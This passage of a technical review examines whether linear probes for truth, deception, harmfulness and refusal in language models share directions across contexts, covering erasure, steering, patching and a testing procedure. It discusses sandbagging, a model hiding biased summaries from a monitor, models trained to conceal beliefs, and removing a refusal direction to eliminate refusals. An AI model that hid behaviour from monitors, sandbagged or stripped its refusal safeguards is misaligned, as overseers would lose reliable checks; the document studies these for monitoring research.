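An offset, a difference in scale or a reversed sign can't explain the result, because refitting the intercept removes the offset and refitting the coefficients corrects the scale or sign. Too little data is also an unlikely explanation. In the earlier example, with 4,096 units and 200 training examples per class, a probe has an AUROC of 0.82 on new examples. If six other tasks had the same code and noise, averaging their probes would cancel much of the sampling error and give an AUROC of about 0.95 on the target task. With a fully shared code,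 the rebuilt probe should therefore beat the task's own probe.

But the test compares the rebuilt probe with one that can use everything in the target task, including shortcut cues found nowhere else. The rebuilt probe would also score lower if the tasks shared only part of their code. In the table's row for a cosine of 0.3, a probe along the shared component alone would have an AUROC of 0.78 in every task, yet the sum of six other probes scores only 0.74 and the task's own probe scores 0.92. The experiment is good evidence that much of what the probes use is specific to each task, but it does not show that the tasks share nothing.

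### Success on held-out datasets

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different datasets share a representation of truth. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to check). Average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. They then trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on one that was left out. Averages for the five instruction-tuned models rose to between 0.73 and 0.91, while those for the three older GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56.

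In the table, codes at right angles could not produce this success. But the two conditions differ in more than the number of datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether a given answer was correct, the probability it gave to "yes" separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA could not learn to rely on confidence, because confidence does not predict correctness there, but a probe whose training data included ordinary questions could. Its success would then be evidence of a shared code for confidence, not for truth. Training on SciQ alone and testing on CommonsenseQA would show whether the improvement requires several datasets or just a more similar one.

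Cho and colleagues also improved transfer with a simpler change. For Qwen2-7B, they kept TruthfulQA as the only training data but first reduced the activity to the five dimensions most closely related to the labels. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. The model and its code directions did not change, so the near-chance scores on SciQ and CommonsenseQA partly reflected how the researchers had fitted the weights. Noise in the discarded dimensions had lowered the first set of scores, so those scores did not show that the codes were separate.

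Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98 to 0.99. The cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of 0.08. They conclude that the correctness signal is present in HaluEval but points in a different direction.

A nearly orthogonal direction does not explain scores that low. With equal noise in all directions, a cosine of −0.08 and an AUROC of 0.98 within HaluEval would give a transferred AUROC of about 0.43. Something else must have lowered the scores, such as a cue that goes with correct answers in one dataset and incorrect answers in the other. HaluEval seems to contain an easy cue. Probes on the smallest GPT-2 model reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. Since the probes found so little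 knowledge of science or common sense in this model, they probably did not rely on factual knowledge to detect the hallucinations.

Stronger evidence of a shared truth direction comes from probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. They trained the probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes were 97% accurate for two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. *How High Is 0.6?* compares these results with those of a classifier given only the wording of each statement. With the same training and test data, that classifier was 49% accurate, so words or phrases shared by the two sets of statements cannot explain the transfer. The transfer could still come from a cue found only in the models' activity, such as the probability they assigned to the last word.

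Marks and Tegmark's probes also show how training on a single dataset can hide a general direction. When they trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the larger model. The wording classifier scored 0%. A statement that starts with a high number is usually true if it says "larger than" and false if it says "smaller than", so a probe that learned this cue would get the "smaller than" statements wrong. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the cue. For the smaller model, the probe trained this way transferred almost perfectly to a completely different subject.

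### Two different variables

The two sides often use "truth" for different variables. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement in the model's input from the correctness of the model's output. Liu and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark gave the model true and false text. Ying and colleagues mostly did the same, but added lies that the model told under pressure or instruction. Orgad and colleagues, and Azizian and colleagues, studied ordinary mistakes in the model's own answers.

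Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When asked for the capital, it answers "Sydney", and the researcher labels the answer incorrect. A perfect probe for what the model represents as true would classify the answer as true and be marked wrong. To predict such mistakes, a probe needs other information, such as whether the question is hard or the subject unfamiliar. The signs of a hard question probably differ between arithmetic and trivia, so a probe trained to predict mistakes in one could easily transfer poorly to the other, even if the model represented truth in the same way in both.

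Evidence from Orgad and colleagues suggests that correctness probes use this kind of information. They placed probes at the end of the question, before Mistral-7B had written any of its answer, so the probes could not have been detecting the truth of that answer. The probes still predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA, 0.82 on a test of gender bias and 0.72 on mathematics. Probes on the words of the answer did better, at 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92. At the last word of the response, the AUROC for TriviaQA was only 0.71. Azizian and colleagues placed their probes at the end of the response, so they may have missed much of the signal about the answer.

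The contrast is clearest for transfer between mathematics and general facts. The correctness probes of Azizian and colleagues failed to transfer between these domains. Poulis and colleagues used one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but gave it statements to read. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of statements about cities. The average was 1.00 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct. These results are hard to reconcile with entirely separate truth codes for arithmetic and geography, but they are compatible with separate signals for whether the model is about to make a mistake.

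Transfer has limits for supplied statements too. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country, then tested it on statements about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The model may work out the truth of the five-city statements differently, but they also differ in other ways, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of length.

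They also found that weights can become almost orthogonal even when the statements and the variable stay the same. They trained one set of probes on bare statements about cities and another on the same statements preceded by a question about whether they were correct. In the early and middle layers, the two sets of weights had low cosines, and for the simplest statements they were close to orthogonal. A low cosine between weights from two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the datasets involve different kinds of truth, since a change of prompt can also produce a low cosine.

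Researchers still disagree about whether a model's own answers share a common truth direction. Azizian and colleagues call their geometries of truth "irreconcilable", while Liu and colleagues' results suggest that enough variety in training would reveal one. Neither study settles the question, because the first study's seven datasets may be too few to bring out a weak shared component, and the second's 41 datasets used supplied answers rather than the model's own.

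A direct test would use the same questions for both variables. A researcher could have one model answer questions from dozens of tasks, then give it correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. For each kind of answer, the researcher would train a probe on most of the tasks and measure its AUROC on the rest. If the probe for supplied answers worked on new tasks and the probe for the model's own answers did not, each side would be largely right about the variable it had measured.

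## Removing or changing a direction to test whether it is shared

A probe only reads activity, so its success or failure does not settle whether two contexts share a direction. Two further tests change the activity. A researcher can erase whatever makes the variable readable in context A and check whether it remains readable in context B, or push activity along A's code direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes in B.

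### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method of erasure called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable, and scale its weights w to length one.
2. Replace every activity vector x with x − (w·x)w. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every example, so the classifier is useless.
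3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the commoner class.

"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tests INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still tell them apart with 85% accuracy, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

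The number of INLP rounds needed to erase a variable is a poor guide to how many directions encode it. In the earlier two-unit example, the classes differ only in the first unit, but the noise is correlated, so the best probe has weights (1, −0.8). Projecting out those weights leaves the direction (0.8, 1), where the classes still differ and a new probe has an AUROC of 0.75. INLP therefore needs two rounds to erase a variable encoded along one direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting out the difference between the class averages once hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining activity less.

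### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why a single step can be enough. For any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activity. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activity as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change:

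1. Subtract the overall average and whiten the activity, which means transforming it so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the class difference in the whitened activity, and each example's component along it.
3. Convert that component back to the original coordinates and subtract it from the original vector.

With two classes, these steps reduce to

x′ = x − δ (w·(x − m)) / (w·δ)

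where δ is the class difference, m is the overall average and w is the best linear classifier's weight vector. The weights estimate how much of the class difference each example contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along δ. In the two-unit example, it replaces the first unit's deviation from its average with 0.8 times the second unit's. This keeps the noise that the units share. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting the first unit to its average.

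LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit LEACE. It also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to its parts. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example that gender might be unreadable across people from many professions but still readable among the nurses. Something similar can happen with truth if a researcher pools equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The components along t_P then cancel in the class difference, so LEACE removes t_G and leaves t_P, which can still separate true from false within either kind of statement.

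*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal class averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If every negative example scores 0, while three-quarters of positives score +1 and the rest score −3, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75.

### What shared and separate codes predict

To test for a shared code, the researcher fits the eraser in A, applies it unchanged to B and trains a new probe on B. If the two code directions lie along the same line, the class averages in B also become equal regardless of B's offset, gain or noise, which is an advantage over a transfer test. If the directions are at right angles and the noise is equal and uncorrelated, erasure leaves B's class difference intact.

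If a new probe can still separate the classes in B after A's direction is erased, the two code directions are not identical, but they may be very close. With equal, uncorrelated noise, the erasure reduces the distance between the classes in B from D to D sin θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. If D is 20 standard deviations and θ is only 10 degrees, the classes are still 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a new probe can reach an AUROC of 0.99. The fraction of the class distance that remains, sin θ, is therefore more informative than the AUROC.

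The researcher also needs to check that the variable has become unreadable in new examples from A. In the earlier example with 4,096 units and 200 examples per class, the estimated class difference is about 65 degrees from the true one. An eraser based on that estimate would miss most of the signal in A, so finding the variable still readable in B would not be evidence that B uses a different direction.

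Redundant copies of a signal also make the result harder to interpret. Suppose two units carry the variable in A, each with a class distance of 2 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, while only the second unit carries it in B. LEACE fitted in A removes the direction (1, 1). AUROC in B then falls only from 0.92 to 0.84, although the second unit carries the variable in both contexts. If the units are exact copies in A, a sparse probe may use only the first. One round of INLP then has no effect on the variable in B, but a second round removes it completely.

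Running many rounds of removal is risky because each one removes a dimension that B might need for reasons unrelated to the variable. Comparing the damage in B with the damage from removing the same number of directions fitted to an unrelated label would show how much of it is specific to the variable.

### Truth directions after erasure

Ying and colleagues used both methods to look for general and specific truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B. In their version of INLP, they first trained a probe on all their truth and deception datasets together, projected out its direction and repeated the process. They then removed directions shared by some domains but not all. Finally, with the general directions still removed from the activity, they ran INLP separately on each domain.

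The first general direction had an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain, and later general directions also worked well across domains. In the second stage, most directions were accurate in their own domain but near chance in the others. Ying and colleagues take this as constructive evidence that general and specific directions coexist.

The evidence for several general directions is weaker than it looks, because a joint probe may add separate codes together, and INLP can find several directions even when the classes differ along only one. Suppose the classes are 20 standard deviations apart along a single line. Five orthogonal directions, each with a cosine of 0.45 to that line, would each separate the classes by about nine standard deviations.

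The evidence that some directions are domain-specific is again failed transfer, measured here by accuracy. An offset alone can reduce accuracy to chance. A direction that works in only one domain could also reflect a quirk of that domain's dataset. An AI model wrote most of the true and false statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features.

In a second experiment, they used LEACE to erase one of the five truth types, then trained new probes on every domain. AUROC for the erased type fell to about 0.5, while probes for the other domains did as well as before on their own data. These classes separate so easily that this could happen even if the code directions differed by only a few degrees.

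After erasure, the new probes still worked well in some other domains but failed completely in others, depending on which type the researchers had erased and which domain they had trained on. A single component shared equally by all domains would not produce such uneven results. If every pair of code directions had a cosine of 0.5, for example, erasing one direction would reduce the cosine between every remaining pair to 0.33. The uneven failures suggest that some domains overlap mainly through the erased type's direction, while others have something else in common, though differences in noise between domains could also contribute.

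Ying and colleagues then fitted a model that divides the activity into subspaces, each shared by a particular group of domains. It assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. But the fit penalises each subspace by its size, however many domains use it, so one shared subspace incurs a smaller penalty than several specific ones. This may partly explain why single-domain directions played a small role.

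### Steering along a truth direction

Erasure shows what a researcher can still read from the model's activity, but not what the model uses. Steering tests what the model uses by adding a multiple of a direction to the activity while the model runs. If A and B share a code that the model uses, adding A's direction should change behaviour in B in much the same way as adding B's own direction. If the codes are separate, only B's own direction should have that effect.

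Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. Their measure was

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and they recorded how much it changed when they added a truth direction, multiplied by −2, at layer 15. They tested one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones, some of which came from earlier datasets of factual statements.

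The domain-specific directions raised the measure by an average of 0.05, which means the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the measure by 0.07, a fall of about 7% in the ratio. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. The domain-specific directions mostly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest because steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answer.

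They offer two explanations. The first is that the general direction doesn't match the test well. SimpleQA measures factual knowledge, which many of the specific directions came from, while the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. The direction for sycophantic lying lowered the measure even more than the general one did, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction is only a sum of specific directions, and the model uses only the specific ones.

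The second explanation fits the numbers less well. Adding a direction that the model ignores should have no effect, but the general direction had a larger effect on average than the specific ones, with the opposite sign. The sum of directions that mostly help would not obviously be harmful either, unless sycophancy dominates the sum. Because the experiment used a single factual test set, it cannot show whether a direction from one domain affects behaviour in another. A stronger test of sharing would be to steer with each domain's direction in every domain, alongside random directions of the same length.

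### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers studying why models refuse requests have used interventions as well as probes to argue that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. These two variables usually go together, and earlier work often used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness too.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's activity grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request. By the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, it grouped by whether the model would refuse. For Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

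Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, which the model answered with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A change of gain cannot explain this, because the two directions had different effects on the same prompt.

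The effect of the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A reader commenting on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post about the paper pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. They replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by triggering words with a refusing meaning. In one of their examples, a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, this would mean that the model now considers the bomb harmless. Using neutral answers, such as A and B, and swapping their meanings would distinguish a changed judgement from a preference for the word "No".

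Later work mostly supports a distinction between compliance and perceived harmfulness, but the angle between their directions can vary by layer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar contrast in a model trained to reason. Steering against compliance made the model say that it could not assist, while steering against perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly orthogonal at layer 27. Measuring at only one of those layers could therefore suggest that the directions are shared or that they are separate, depending on the layer chosen.

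Low cosines can also easily occur by chance just before a model answers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured an effective dimension of only 9 to 15 at that point in four models. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.10, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. But nearly 30% of random pairs of directions in a 15-dimensional space have a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10.

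An intervention in the same study provides better evidence. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and left its score on moral judgement almost unchanged (0.73 versus 0.75). Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the activity related to morality from one request to a matched one. As more was copied, the effect on moral judgement kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. In Llama, by contrast, refusal depended on broader moral content.

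Separate directions can still belong to one process. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that changing one of two orthogonal directions can affect the other in later layers, so orthogonal directions need not be independent under intervention. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced such a link between harmfulness and refusal. Across 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, they compared attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Harmfulness was easier to read from what the attention blocks added to the model's activity, and the feed-forward blocks contributed more to refusal after post-training.

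Weng and colleagues changed the attention blocks' output, which altered the later tendency to refuse. Much of that effect disappeared when they restored the original output of the later feed-forward blocks. This helps explain why steering along the harmfulness direction causes refusals even where that direction is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction.

### When interventions mislead

Steering can push activity outside its normal range. If activity along a direction usually stays within three standard deviations of its average, adding ten standard deviations puts the model in a state unlike those it was trained on, and a change in behaviour may have little to do with the variable. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying the value along a direction from another real example, but the copied value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activity.

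A null effect may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer or strength. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that adding the harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model affected refusal words, but the effect disappeared before the output. Other parts of a network may also compensate for a change. Before concluding that A's direction does nothing in B, the researcher should show that B's own direction changes B's behaviour at the same layer and strength.

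A positive effect can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

| Unit | Normal activity | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disconnected) | x | 0 |
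| 2 (dormant) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 (in use) | x | 1 |

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with an input of 5. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, so the activity becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An input of 5 would produce the same output, although the patch did not change the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output.

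Projecting the direction out would be just as misleading. It changes the activity from (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero and wrongly suggests that the network depends on that direction. Patching one unit at a time gives the right answer. Copying unit 1 or unit 2 from the other run changes nothing, but copying unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5.

In a real network, the relevant parts are rarely single units. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a direction into a part that the next set of weights ignores and a part that it uses. They suspect an illusion if patching only the used part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) showed that this check also rejects the third unit. Patching that unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching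 only the part that the output weights use changes it to 1.8. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on choosing the right name in a sentence, patching a learned direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues make a good case against the check as a general test of faithfulness, but the underlying problem remains. In the three-unit network, patching (1, 1, 0) still produces the right output by a route that the network never uses. In a test of sharing, such a route could make A's direction appear to work in B even if B has a separate code.

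Makelov and colleagues argue that the problem is less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, than inside a feed-forward layer. Ying and colleagues added their truth directions to a layer's output, which feeds into the residual stream, so the problem is less likely to affect their steering results than results from patching inside a layer.

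## A procedure for testing probe-transfer claims

A deception, truth or harm probe that fails in a new context is unreliable as a monitor there whatever the cause, because a misplaced threshold can make it miss lies just as a separate representation can. But the cause matters a great deal if a researcher wants to know what the model represents.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a failure that matters for monitoring but is not evidence of separate representations. They trained probes on the activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks. A linear probe trained the same way, but scored by the highest value of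 a moving average, missed 1.73%. The weights could evidently pick out the harmful passage, but averaging over the whole prompt diluted its score, because a request of 500 tokens makes up about 0.06% of a prompt of 900,000. The second probe was still a poor monitor, since it raised false alarms on 13.55% of long, ordinary coding prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 0.5% and 8.20% for the averaging probe.

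### The steps in order

The procedure below is for finding out what the model represents. The easiest checks come first, because any of them may explain why the map transferred poorly.

1. Write down the claim, the layer and token position it concerns, and what "separate" means in it: different code directions, orthogonal subspaces, different read-out weights or different mechanisms.
2. Train a probe in B and test it on new examples from B. If this probe fails too, poor transfer from A is no evidence about sharing.
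3. Check that the labels in A and B mark the same variable.
4. Report AUROC within B beside accuracy at the original threshold.
5. Test transfer from B to A as well as from A to B.
6. Refit A's probe in B in stages: first the intercept, then the scale, then the weights on a few directions chosen in A, then all the weights.
7. Match the range of the variable and balance any cues, then train in A again.
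8. Train on several contexts and test on one left out of training.
9. Compare the class differences in A and B with each other, using reference values for identical and unrelated codes.
10. If the claim is about what the model uses, erase or steer along A's direction in B.

### Checking the labels

Labels for deception are hard to match across datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors are effectively trained to detect lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also distinguish strategic deception, which aims to create a false belief in someone else, from conditioned responses that merely mislead, like an opossum playing dead. In one of their examples, a model trained to summarise loan applications learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically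 without mentioning nationality, which a monitor would have penalised. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing critical summaries. If it was a habit, a probe for strategic deception should give those summaries a low score. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the prompt in ways that should alter the model's beliefs, then checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

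Instructions to lie can also stand in for lying itself. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset tell the model to be honest and half tell it to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the share of examples in which the instruction matches what the model did:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If they are 2% and 94%, agreement is 96%, so a probe that detected only the instruction would look like an excellent lie detector. As a check, the study inserted replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions. As a precaution against this problem, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives its lie probe the question and the reply, but not the system prompt containing the instruction. It also scores the probe on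 three kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

If a model was trained to hide a belief, the researcher needs evidence that it holds that belief. *Did you lie?* tests for this in models trained to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The test tasks depend on the belief without asking about it. One example is translating a first-person sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. A model built on Qwen 3.6 27B showed the intended belief in 78% of cases, compared with 49% for an earlier model from Liars' Bench, a collection of lie-detection tests (Kretschmar et al., 2025).

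The same study found possible label errors in Liars' Bench. In one setting, models under pressure give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge. An automated checker disputed the answer key for 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every dispute meant a wrong label, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model can contradict its own belief even when the answer key is wrong.

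### Ranking, direction and position

AUROC and accuracy often diverge in recent transfer studies. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes across 20 domains and found an average AUROC of 0.943 between domains, almost the same as the 0.952 within them. Yet a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain produced 26% or more in the worst 5% of transfers. *Cross-Anesthetic ECoG State Decoding Fails at the Decision Threshold, Not the Representation* (2026) found a similar result in recordings from the surface of the brain, where a decoder could rank brain states under a new anaesthetic almost perfectly and still mislabel all of them.

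A transferred probe can also rank examples poorly. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved hazard probes between two benchmarks of images and text, and the false alarm rate rose from 5% to as much as 79.5%. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to about 5%, but the probes then detected far fewer hazards than probes trained on the new benchmark, so an offset was only part of the problem.

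The verdict can also depend on the direction of transfer and on where the researcher reads the activity. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe trained on spontaneous deception at layer 20 was 87% accurate on instructed deception, while a probe trained on instructed deception was 50% accurate on spontaneous deception. At layer 35, the figures were 98% and 87%. An accuracy of exactly 50% suggests that the instructed probe at layer 20 may have put every example in the same class, which AUROC would have revealed. The comparison also changes the reading position along with the type of deception, because the instructed probe was trained on activity from the end of the prompt and tested on activity from the model's response.

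David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained harm probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out dataset. In Gemma 4 12B, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93 when they added an instruction to classify the request and moved the reading position to after that instruction. Across the models where the instruction helped most, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". Poor transfer at one position is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a shared direction at another.

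A single dataset can lower the average over many transfers. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) explains that a probe confined to a single direction can learn only a sign and a scale. Suppose one direction has an AUROC of 0.9 on four datasets and 0.4 on a fifth, for an average of 0.8. A probe trained on the fifth dataset reverses the sign and scores 0.1 on the other four. The average over all 20 transfers is then 0.64, although every probe uses the same line. A table of every pair would show that the fifth dataset causes most of the drop.

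### Refitting in stages and balancing cues

The researcher can test for an offset or a change of gain by refitting the intercept and scale. If AUROC in B is low, the researcher has to change the weights too.

In the next stage, the researcher picks perhaps ten directions using data from A alone, then refits only their weights with labels from B. Recovering much of the lost performance suggests that the variable lies within a small subspace that A also uses. Ten new weights can also pick up unrelated signals, so the researcher should repeat the test with ten directions fitted to an unrelated label in A. If only a full refit works, the directions chosen from A contain little of the information needed to decode the variable in B.

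Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried something similar with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained on sandbagging, using the 100 leading directions of activity in the role-play data, reached 0.869. They then selected a subset of those 100 directions for the original probe by repeatedly adding the one that most improved its score on part of the sandbagging data. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With about 14 directions, its AUROC on the remaining sandbagging data was 0.832.

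Part of that gain could come from the search itself. Suppose the class differences in the two contexts are unrelated and spread at random over 100 uncorrelated directions. The differences will still have the same sign on about half of the directions. If a probe trained in B has an AUROC of 0.87, the probe from A will average 0.5 on B when it uses all 100 directions, but about 0.69 when it uses only the 50 where the signs agree. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would measure this effect.

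Another of their experiments avoids the problem by having a language model choose directions from descriptions of the role-play examples, without any data from the new context. AUROC rose only to 0.662 on sandbagging, but from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading. The insider-trading result is better evidence of a shared component, because no one had used the target labels to choose the directions.

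The next step is to balance cues, and a classifier that sees only the text helps to show how much balancing a dataset needs. Tsatsos found that harm probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words. On requests from other benchmarks, the margin was as small as 0.03. When the margin is that small, wording may explain most of the probe's transfer, good or bad.

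### The transfer ceiling

The ceiling is the transfer that identical codes would produce. Sandhaeger and Siegel derive this ceiling for the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two classes are relative to the noise.

Let δ_A and δ_B be the class differences in A and B, and let M be the inverse of the noise covariance. To measure the distance within A, the researcher estimates δ_A separately from two halves of the data and multiplies the estimates:

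d_AA = δ_A1ᵀ M δ_A2

Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they average out instead of inflating the distance. The distance within B is calculated in the same way, and the distance between contexts is

d_AB = δ_Aᵀ M δ_B

If the codes are identical apart from gain, δ_B equals kδ_A for some positive number k. Apart from sampling error, d_BB is then k² times d_AA, and d_AB is k times d_AA. It follows that

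d_AB = √(d_AA × d_BB)

If the codes are identical, the expected value is the geometric mean of the two within-context distances, which serves as the ceiling. For distances of 4 and 1, the ceiling is 2, so an observed value of 0.5 is a quarter of it. When all three calculations use the same M, this ratio estimates the cosine of the angle between the class differences after whitening the noise. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees.

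The researcher should calculate the ceiling separately for each person or model, then average the ceilings. Suppose one model has distances of 4 and 1 in the two contexts, and another has 1 and 4, so each has a ceiling of 2. Averaging the distances first gives 2.5 in both contexts and a ceiling of 2.5, so identical codes would appear to fall 20% short. The correctly calculated ceiling tends to be slightly too low when the signal is weak, which makes the test less likely to conclude that identical codes differ.

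The rule does not work for classifier accuracy. Squared distances of 4 in A and 1 in B mean that the classes are 2 and 1 noise standard deviations apart. With normally distributed noise and a well-placed threshold, accuracy is 84% in A and 69% in B, and the geometric mean is 76%. But if the codes and noise are identical apart from gain, a well-trained probe from A will be 69% accurate in B, because the classes are harder to tell apart in B. A researcher who expected 76% would wrongly conclude that the codes differ. The probe from B will be 84% accurate in A, which is above the supposed ceiling of 76%.

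A ratio significantly below the ceiling is evidence that the class differences are not identical. To support the claim that the codes are orthogonal, the ratio has to be close to zero, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude moderate overlap. A ratio of 0.25 with an interval from 0.15 to 0.35 is evidence against both identical class differences and orthogonal codes. The class differences may also contain shortcut cues, so the researcher should recalculate the ratio after balancing those cues.

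### Simulations with known answers

The researcher can test the whole procedure on simulated data where the answer is known. One way is to split B's honest examples at random into two groups and add a class difference to one of them. For a positive control, the added difference is A's, scaled to match the size of the real difference in B. For a negative control, it has the same size but is orthogonal to A's after whitening. Both controls keep B's real noise, offset and sample size.

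If the procedure indicates separate codes in the positive control, it would probably give the same wrong result on the real data. If it indicates sharing in the negative control, something other than a shared code is producing the transfer.

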